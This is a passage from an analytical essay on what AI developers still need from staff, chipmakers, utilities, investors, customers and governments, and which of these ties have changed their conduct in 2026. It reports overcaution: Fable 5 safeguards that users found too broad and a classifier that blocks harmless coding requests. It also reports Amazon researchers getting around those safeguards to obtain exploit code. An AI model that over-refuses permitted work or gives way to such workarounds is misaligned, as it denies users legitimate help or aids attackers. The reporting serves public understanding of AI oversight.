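The share of imports was a poor guide because it gave no information about alternatives. The government also asked for advice from the companies that used the most gas, which had an interest in keeping it cheap. Companies gave their investors a less alarming account. In July 2022, BASF told investors that its main German site could keep operating on half its maximum gas demand.

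Tarek Hassan, another economist who commented on the paper, examined what 190 German companies discussed in calls with investors. At the peak of the crisis, gas supply accounted for about 2% of the risks they mentioned, compared with nearly 8% for inflation. Concern about gas was concentrated in utilities and in basic materials such as chemicals. Executives have reasons to reassure investors, but when a company tells investors something very different from what it tells the government, there is good reason to doubt one of the two accounts.

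The mistake still had political consequences. Moll and colleagues report that many people thought fear of a cutoff had made the German government softer on Russia in the spring of 2022. Russia therefore had leverage as long as Germany believed it could not manage without Russian gas. Germany adapted when Russia cut off the gas, and Russia lost most of that leverage.

### When a dependency tie restrains

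A target compares what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by complying. It will give way if:

p × L > C

A company that depends on a supplier will do what the supplier wants only if complying would cost less than the loss it expects from refusing. That expected loss is the loss if the supplier withdraws, multiplied by how much the company thinks refusing raises the chance of withdrawal. Suppose withdrawal would cost the company €100 million and compliance would cost €30 million. The company will comply only if it thinks refusing raises the chance of withdrawal by more than 30 percentage points.

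A dependency can therefore restrain the dependent side only under four conditions. The supplier must be hard to replace and able to bear the losses from withdrawing. Unless one supplier controls nearly the whole market, several must act together. The dependent side must also believe the threat. If any of these conditions fails badly, p or L becomes small, and the others do little to make up for it.

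A supplier is easier to replace when the buyer can wait longer. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced computer chips. Refusing to sell them to China gives leverage only until China can build or buy a close enough substitute. A large stockpile also weakens a threat to cut off supply, because it gives the buyer time to find another source.

Whether a supplier can withhold what it provides depends on its own alternatives. An employee may be essential to a company but unable to stop work for a month because they have no savings. Russia could afford to cut off Germany's gas in 2022 partly because its total export revenue reached a record that year. In the Suez crisis, the United States risked far less by withholding its support than Britain did by losing it.

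Suppliers find it hard to act together because each can gain by defecting. In the example of three firms with 30% of the market each, a joint withdrawal multiplies the price by 19, so any firm that keeps selling can charge far more than before. Suppliers are therefore most tempted to defect when their threat is most powerful. They usually need an organization, such as a union or a government, to keep them acting together. The United States has done this with sanctions that make foreign banks and companies choose between doing business with the target and with America.

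A target is more likely to believe a threat if the supplier has carried out similar ones. In spring 2022, Russia stopped supplying gas to Poland and Bulgaria when they refused to pay in roubles, which gave other buyers good reason to take its threats seriously. But the target must also believe that complying will preserve its supply. If it expects to lose the supply either way, p is zero and it has no reason to change its behaviour. The same is true if it expects to keep the supply whatever it does, as with a power company that serves anyone who pays.

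Even a dependency that meets all four conditions may not meet them for long, because the dependent side can see the danger too. Liu and Yang found that when a close election worsened a country's relations with others, those countries bought less from it over the following years, which reduced its leverage over them. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant country can preserve its leverage by using it sparingly, because frequent threats encourage other countries to build alternatives. AI developers can similarly prepare by designing their own chips or building their own power plants while they still rely on outside suppliers.

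## What do AI developers still need from the rest of society?

Developers' progress on such preparations varies by input. The clearest information is about Anthropic, which had to publish detailed accounts because it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Most of the figures in this section come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and a November amendment, as journalists and analysts have reported them. They describe only one company. Google depends on fewer outsiders because it trains its models on its own processors in its own data centres.

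### Skilled staff

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million, slightly below Nvidia's $7.2 million. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35.3 billion, which implies roughly 5,300 employees. The true number may be higher because the ratio uses the last annual headcount. Revenue per employee is a poor guide to how much a company needs its staff. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, so the ratio would have risen sharply even if every employee had remained essential.

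What employees do is more informative. Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's report on the filing (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Research has sped up far less than code output. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, started from the figure that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was worth as much as before, his models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree.

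The share of code written by AI can also be misleading because AI changes what work a company does, as a reader commented on the Redwood Research blog. Suppose engineers write 1,000 lines a day and Claude adds 9,000 lines of tests and tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. Claude then writes 90% of the code, but the engineers do as much work as before.

#### How Anthropic estimated the 26%

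Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to cover all the work of AI research and development. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

The method builds on a task list that the research group Epoch AI published in June. The list, which Epoch AI calls a first attempt, divides an AI company's research into six categories and over sixty tasks. Epoch AI scored each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic based its figure on ratings from its own models, and those ratings could be biased.

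Any estimate of the share of work that AI leads needs a rule for when AI leads a task, and the rule can make a gradual change look sudden. For example, ten tasks might take equal time, with AI counted as leading a task once the task scores 4. If all ten score 3 in February, the share is zero. If three of them reach 4 by August and the rest stay at 3, the share is 30%, although the average score has risen only from 3 to 3.3.

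#### What would happen if the people left

A removal test would estimate how much of Anthropic's output would remain, and for how long, if a given group of people stopped taking part. Even a perfect estimate of the work Claude leads would not show this. All projects would eventually stop if each one needs a person to choose its goal or approve its result, but much more than 26% of the work might continue if people are doing many tasks that Claude could do nearly as well.

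People can become harder to do without as their share of the work shrinks. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If a job takes nine hours to write and one hour to review, and a model then does the writing instantly, the only hour left is review. An hour's absence by the reviewer then causes a delay as long as the whole job, rather than a tenth of it.

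Reviewing code gives engineers leverage only while the company insists on human review. Competition might push the company to check less code or have another model check it. Engineers who are needed only because company rules require their approval are therefore in a weaker position than engineers with skills that no model has.

Some of the work people still do seems to depend on skill. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic found that users made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

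However, models are also getting better at judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% to 64% when its choices of the next research step were compared with a human's.

The companies also plan to need people less. OpenAI reports that it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, on the grounds that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. Copeland's argument about expected trade implies that these plans already weaken the staff's position.

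Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which people still choose the direction but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. The company would find it very hard to do without those 100 people, but they would be few enough that it could choose them for their loyalty and pay them enormously.

#### Why faster research is a different measure

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company. As Mowshowitz summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

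Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, met when AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it.

These findings are about how much progress Anthropic would lose without AI, but the proposed safeguard depends on how much it would lose without people. A team that works twice as fast with AI might still achieve nothing without its human members. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring this dependence on people, because it compares the use of agents with the cost of human labour and records how researchers spend their time. If a company's spending on agents rises while its payroll shrinks, it is probably replacing people, but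 if both rise, it may need people as much as before.

Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. An index that relied on such evidence would be hard for the public to verify.

### Chips and computing

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or 57% of its revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company. By the November amendment, the company had agreed to purchases and leases totaling about $895 billion, with roughly half to be spent before 2031.

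Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives lower figures from the October filing: at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including leased chips. The designers of an index would have to choose which of these to count as "computing commitments" before they could use it to detect a trend.

Four companies, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, account for at least $390 billion of the $475 billion, or 82%. Even if they had equal shares, Anthropic would score about 0.17 on Hirschman's index of concentration, the same as a buyer with six equal suppliers. That is fairly diversified, but these suppliers share suppliers of their own. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all design AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures for all three, using machines from ASML. Anthropic could probably survive a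 dispute with one cloud company. If TSMC stopped production, new processors would become scarce for nearly everyone, although those already installed would keep working.

Nvidia's results, published in November 2026, suggest that its chips are hard to replace. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. A company can rarely keep that much of its revenue unless its customers lack good alternatives, though net income can also include gains on shares it owns.

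About 93% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres. This shows how much Nvidia depends on the companies that build them, not how much those companies depend on Nvidia. Nvidia could hardly afford to stop selling to all of them, but it could much more easily refuse one developer while others wanted the same chips.

Anthropic is trying to widen its choice of chips. Sacra describes an agreement to lease Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom, and a report by The Information that a 15-person team at Anthropic is using Claude to help design the company's own chips. Both efforts reduce Anthropic's need for Nvidia, but a factory would still have to make any chips Anthropic designs.

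### Electricity and sites

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency projected in November 2026 that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and delays in grid connections are among the limits on growth.

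There are thousands of power companies worldwide, and before construction a developer can choose among regions that want the investment. But a finished data centre cannot move, and usually only one grid serves it. Local people and utilities therefore have the most leverage when a developer has settled on a site but still needs a grid connection. On-site generators would reduce that leverage, though most still need fuel.

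Anthropic gets most of its electricity indirectly, because cloud companies own the data centres where its models run. An index that counted only Anthropic's direct suppliers might show no dependence on power companies.

### Outside capital

Anthropic depends less on investors than its reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 suggests. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which cost the company no cash, accounted for $94.3 billion of the loss. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

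Anthropic could run without new investors for now. Its existing investors can sell their shares to others, but they cannot take back the money they invested. They will regain leverage if Anthropic needs more money.

Anthropic may well need more outside funding. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. The remainder that Anthropic expects to incur before 2031 averages about $116 billion a year, whereas its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Unless sales keep growing quickly, the company will have to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate its commitments.

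### Paying customers

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than 10%. Their share in the third quarter was 21%. Over the preceding 12 months, more than 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, paying roughly $230 each. If a million of them left, Anthropic would lose less than 1% of its revenue.

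Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, compared with the $895 billion that Anthropic had promised to others. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering discounts to companies that sign fixed multi-year contracts.

Half the companies in the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried reports that Anthropic accounts for less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses. Leaving could still be painful, since gas was also a small part of Germany's costs. But these companies can usually switch providers. Sacra notes that many use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Forbes report that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

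Customers who can easily switch between AI developers have leverage over each developer separately. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, for example, puts pressure on Anthropic but doesn't reduce the AI industry's income. To have leverage over the industry, customers would have to be able to manage without AI, or at least with much less of it.

### Data

Developers have already copied most of the public text they want, so the people who wrote it can no longer withhold it, though they can still sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. For new data, developers rely on paid experts, their users, and increasingly other AI models. Developers treat the proportions as a trade secret, so it is hard to tell how much new data still comes from people.

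In its filing, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one. If they are right, some developers are paying Anthropic for data from Claude that they might once have needed people to write.

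### Legal permission

For most purposes, a developer can get permission from only one source in each country. For example, according to the cover of Anthropic's filing, the company may not sell its shares until the registration takes effect. A developer can build in another country, but only the American authorities can grant the permission required under American law.

In the United States, developers' need for government permission appears to be growing. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now licenses the most capable models in practice.

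### Companies that invest in their own customers

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fried points out that these companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Google's hosting agreement is worth at least $121.3 billion, according to Sacra.

In a circular deal, a chipmaker or cloud company buys shares in a developer, and the developer uses the money to buy the investor's chips or computing. The investor gets its money back as revenue and keeps the shares, which may rise in value as the developer grows. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's accounts, which recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026.

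For example, a developer rents computing from a cloud company, the cloud company buys chips from a chipmaker, and the developer sells subscriptions to the public. Each sale creates two ties, one in each direction. The four parties therefore have six of the 12 possible ties, a density of 0.50.

The chipmaker then invests $10 billion in the developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's processors. The two had no direct ties before and now have one in each direction, so the density rises to 8/12, or 0.67. But the three companies still have only one tie to the public, the developer's need for subscription money. If subscriptions bring in $10 billion a year, the developer now depends on them less, because they supply half of that year's money instead of all of it.

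The public may still be paying indirectly, because the chipmaker's $10 billion may ultimately have come from businesses and households. The index could avoid false growth by treating developers, cloud companies and chipmakers as one group and counting only what the group needs from outside it. That would discard information about which company could stop another, so the index should report figures with and without this grouping.

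Cross-investment also affects whether a supplier would carry out a threat to cut off an AI developer. If Amazon stopped providing computing to Anthropic, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's strategic partners hold non-voting shares, so they cannot easily use their ownership to influence the company instead.

### The ties compared

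Each row below describes something a developer needs from outsiders, and the second column also covers how much the supplier needs the developer. The ratings of concentration and replaceability are rough judgements, and the figures for capital and customers are Anthropic's.

| What the developer needs, and from whom | Need in the other direction | Concentration | Replaceability | Trend in the developer's need | No public data on |
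|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work from skilled staff | Staff need pay, but many could work elsewhere | Low overall, high for a few roles | Rising for coding, lower for judgement and review | Falling per unit of work | Output if staff left |
| Chips from designers and manufacturers | Strong for the industry, weaker for one developer | Very high in manufacturing | Low for several years | Growing, with more choice of designs | Work lost if one manufacturer stopped |
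| Electricity and sites from utilities, often through cloud companies | Moderate | High at each site, low worldwide | Low once a site is built | Growing | Electricity used by each developer's models |
| Capital from investors and lenders | Strong for those already invested | Moderate | High while cash lasts | Low now, likely to grow before 2031 | Share of investment that returns as purchases |
| Revenue from customers | Varies, and many can switch developers | Top five supply about 25% | High for small customers, lower for large ones | Growing in total, less reliant on the top five | Revenue from other AI companies |
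| Data from authors, experts and users | Weak for authors | Unknown | Rising where models can generate data | Unclear | Spending and sources |
| Permission from governments | Some need for tax revenue and AI services | One authority per country for most purposes | Very low within a country | Growing in the United States | How likely a refusal is |

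## Which ties have changed what an AI developer did?

A developer can need something badly and still ignore the people who supply it. To find out which ties restrain developers, one has to look at what they did after somebody withheld something from them or threatened to. The clearest sign that a developer changed course is that it dropped a plan it had already announced, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

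### Permission to release a model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department put both under export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

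Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied at once but objected publicly, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases.

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to find weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the workaround as giving access to the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputes this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write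 the same code.

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

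This is about as clear as such evidence gets, because a company does not normally withdraw its best product three days after launching it, and Anthropic said openly that it would rather not have done so. The tie also met all four conditions for leverage. No other authority could grant the permission, the government lost little by refusing it, Anthropic had good reason to take the order seriously, and the government did not need to coordinate its own departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the controls had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one.

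It is less clear that anyone became safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier blocks assistance that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government never published evidence against it.

#### OpenAI's delayed release

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for the limit, and that the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch, so the request changed its plans. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

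Nobody had formally ordered OpenAI to do anything. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI also gave a safety reason in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), where it said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain how people might use it.

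OpenAI's account also supports Conner to some extent. The company objected to this kind of government process as a long-term arrangement, but said it had agreed because doing so was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It therefore expected refusal to delay the release more than compliance would, which gave the government leverage whether or not the treatment of Anthropic had anything to do with it.

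### The government as a customer

Earlier in 2026, the same government tried to move Anthropic in the other direction. The best account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which separates the facts both sides accept from those they contest.

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

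On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. He would also bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

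Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies began removing Claude within hours. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

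Anthropic kept the two restrictions. In August the District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down the bans and the designation. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and in September an appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

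#### Why the threat failed

Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's money. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.3% of the company's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026. Revenue was much lower in February, but it was growing fast, and having other customers made the Pentagon's business easier to lose. Martin and colleagues similarly argue that trade with third countries makes a country more willing to risk its trade with an enemy.

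The wider ban was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts, so Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have stopped them from selling Anthropic computing power. He was using one tie, in which the government was only a customer, to threaten nearly all of Anthropic's other ties. Anthropic may have expected the courts to stop him, but no court had ruled when it refused. Within a month, the District Court had temporarily blocked the measures.

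Anthropic also had reasons beyond money to refuse. It told the court that removing the two restrictions would undermine its founding purpose. Because it recruits people by promising caution, it might also have lost staff and customers if it had agreed. Principle and self-interest both favoured refusal, so no one can separate their influence on the decision.

The government's lawyers later argued that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. The judge concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company from punishment. If Anthropic had known this in February, it would have had no reason to accept. But Hegseth had told it that accepting would avoid the punishment, so the judge's later conclusion cannot explain why it refused.

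The Pentagon could replace Claude, though not immediately. Its chief technology officer said in June that it had completed roughly two-thirds of the move to other systems, MeriTalk reports, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* gives 30 September as the planned end date. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its model out of certain uses but did not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI.

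#### Two demands from one government

Anthropic defied the government in February, when the government was threatening to stop buying from it and to scare off other buyers. It obeyed in June, when the government withheld the permission Anthropic needed to keep serving foreign users lawfully.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the June demand was also easier to accept. It required a stricter classifier and a few weeks without two products, whereas the February demand concerned the company's central commitments. Anthropic objected to how the government used its power to block releases, but it had already said that governments should be able to block unsafe ones through a fair and transparent legal process. The contrast fits the view that permission gives more leverage than purchases, but some of the difference must come from what the government was asking for.

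Leverage over a developer also does not guarantee caution. Within four months, the same administration pressed one company to loosen its limits on military use and then to tighten its limits on cybersecurity.

### Staff

In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would let the contract expire the following year, and soon afterwards it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest was probably the main reason for both decisions, since the company had defended the work until its employees objected. Bad publicity may also have contributed, and Google lost little money by giving up the contract, which was tiny compared with its revenue. Other contractors continued the project, and in 2025 Google removed the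 pledge about weapons from its principles.

OpenAI's staff had a larger effect in November 2023. The company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board left.

The employees' threat to leave met the conditions for leverage unusually well. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its staff, and they acted together. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could afford to leave and their threat was credible. But the staff did not win alone. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, and other investors wanted Altman back as well. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, which they could hardly do if the company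 fell apart.

The threat restored a chief executive against the wishes of a board whose formal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. People still disagree about whether the board had good reasons to remove him. Dependence on staff gives a developer reason to do what its staff want, and in this case they wanted their employer to survive with its leader in place. Whether or not the board was right, the episode doesn't support the idea that such dependence automatically favours caution.

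In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

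These departures drew much public attention, but there is no clear sign that either company delayed a model or changed a policy because of them. OpenAI's promise of stronger controls is weak evidence of a change, because a company under criticism would make such a promise whether or not it had changed its plans.

Employees lose their leverage over a developer once they resign. The OpenAI employees of 2023 had leverage because they were still there and had said what it would take to keep them. People who leave one at a time make no such demand, and each is easier to replace than 700 colleagues leaving together. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and would complain most if they stayed, are often the first to leave. Bengio's advice might slow a developer down if many people followed it at once, but if only the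 most cautious did, the remaining staff would be less likely to object to anything. As AI takes over more of the work, even a mass departure may do less damage to a developer than it would have done to OpenAI in 2023.

### Investors

The Pentagon dispute also worried investors, and Anthropic told the District Court that some had contacted the company. Anthropic did not change course. This is only weak evidence that investors lack influence, since they may have asked for reassurance without demanding that the company give in.

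Anthropic has since set its voting rules so that new shareholders could not force it to. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) explains the rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the vote, so all the other shareholders together could not outvote them.

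Founders who sell or give away shares normally lose the votes attached to them. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but they can do so without losing control. Their special vote ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it.

Anthropic can therefore raise money from the public without having to follow its instructions. Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's conduct can sell, which may lower the share price. That would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive to raise money later.

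This structure seems to reduce outside restraint, and it could make Anthropic either safer or less safe. Shareholders usually want growth, so a board that doesn't answer to them can more easily delay a profitable model, but it could also ignore shareholders who thought the company reckless. The effect depends on how the trustees and founders use the power the structure gives them. An index that recorded only how much money Anthropic raises from the public would show a growing dependency tie, even though investors have almost no say.

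### Other customers

Ordinary customers change what developers do, mostly by complaining that products refuse too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's purposes. There is no record that the agency made a threat, but a sensible supplier fixes a customer's problem before the customer thinks of leaving. Loosening a safeguard for disease experts may well have been the right decision.

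Customer objections do not always change what a developer does. Many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, but Anthropic kept them. It also began storing Fable users' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, although it said this had real downsides with customers. After the June order, it made the model stricter still, as the government wanted, even though customers wanted fewer restrictions.

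Evidence that customers have made a developer more cautious by leaving is much harder to find. Very many small customers would have to leave before Anthropic lost much revenue. Large customers matter more, but those who contacted Anthropic after the Pentagon's announcement were mainly afraid of the government, and their alarm increased the pressure on the company to drop its restrictions. A count of customers who might leave would not show whether they would leave because a developer was too reckless or too careful.

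### Cases that leave no record

All these episodes became known because somebody argued in public, went to court or resigned. If a developer drops a risky plan because it expects the government to object, outsiders have nothing to report. Suppose a company considers ten risky releases. It abandons eight because it expects the government to block them and attempts the other two, and the government blocks one. Outsiders see one blocked release, although the need for permission affected nine of the ten decisions.

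In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic agreed in private talks to drop most of its restrictions, months before the public ultimatum. This was arguably the Pentagon's greatest success, but it is well documented only because the talks later broke down and Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had also given up the last two restrictions, there would have been no lawsuit and perhaps no public record that it had resisted.

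Failed pressure can also go unrecorded, as when a supplier makes a vague threat, receives a polite refusal and does nothing. The public record therefore leaves out both successes and failures that stayed private, and no one knows which are more common. It probably understates the effect of government permission more than the effects of the other ties, because developers know they need permission and can plan around it. The record will not improve soon, either. In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing new models but kept it secret, and it was still unpublished in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

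Altman's remark about the open launch he had planned is valuable because it records what OpenAI would otherwise have done. Without such statements, a release that the government delayed looks the same as one that the company always meant to introduce slowly.

Outsiders can also influence a developer without withholding anything from it. A report by Amazon's researchers led to the June controls, even though cutting Anthropic off would be expensive for Amazon. A company that works closely with a developer can discover a problem, and the government can act once it learns of the problem. This influence depends on what outsiders can inspect, which a measure of money and supplies would not capture.

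### How the ties rank

The table ranks the ties by how clearly they have changed a developer's conduct.

| Rank | Tie | Clearest effect | Which way it pushed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission from the state | Anthropic withdrew two models, and OpenAI limited a launch | Towards caution | OpenAI also had safety reasons for a phased release |
| 2 | Staff acting together | OpenAI reinstated Altman, and Google gave up Project Maven | Towards caution at Google, disputed at OpenAI | Investors also pressed OpenAI, and staff may matter less now |
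| 3 | Large customers | Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use | Away from caution | It refused to drop the last two under a far greater threat |
| 4 | Investors | Microsoft's offer strengthened the threat by OpenAI's staff | Disputed | No case in which investors clearly succeeded alone |
| 5 | Small customers and individual resignations | None clearly established | Both ways | Gradual effects would be hard to see |

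Permission's first place is fairly secure for the United States in 2026. The order changed Anthropic's conduct within hours, and no other explanation for the change is plausible. But both examples come from one administration in one month, and a government less willing to act, or a court less willing to let it act, could produce a different result. Permission also depends on officials, because it restrains a developer only when they choose to use it that way.

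The order of second and third place is much less certain. Staff rank above large customers mainly because of one episode in 2023, when a rich company was offering to hire them all. One more successful demand by a large customer, or one more failed protest by staff, could reverse the order. The remaining ties rank lower mostly because evidence about them is lacking.

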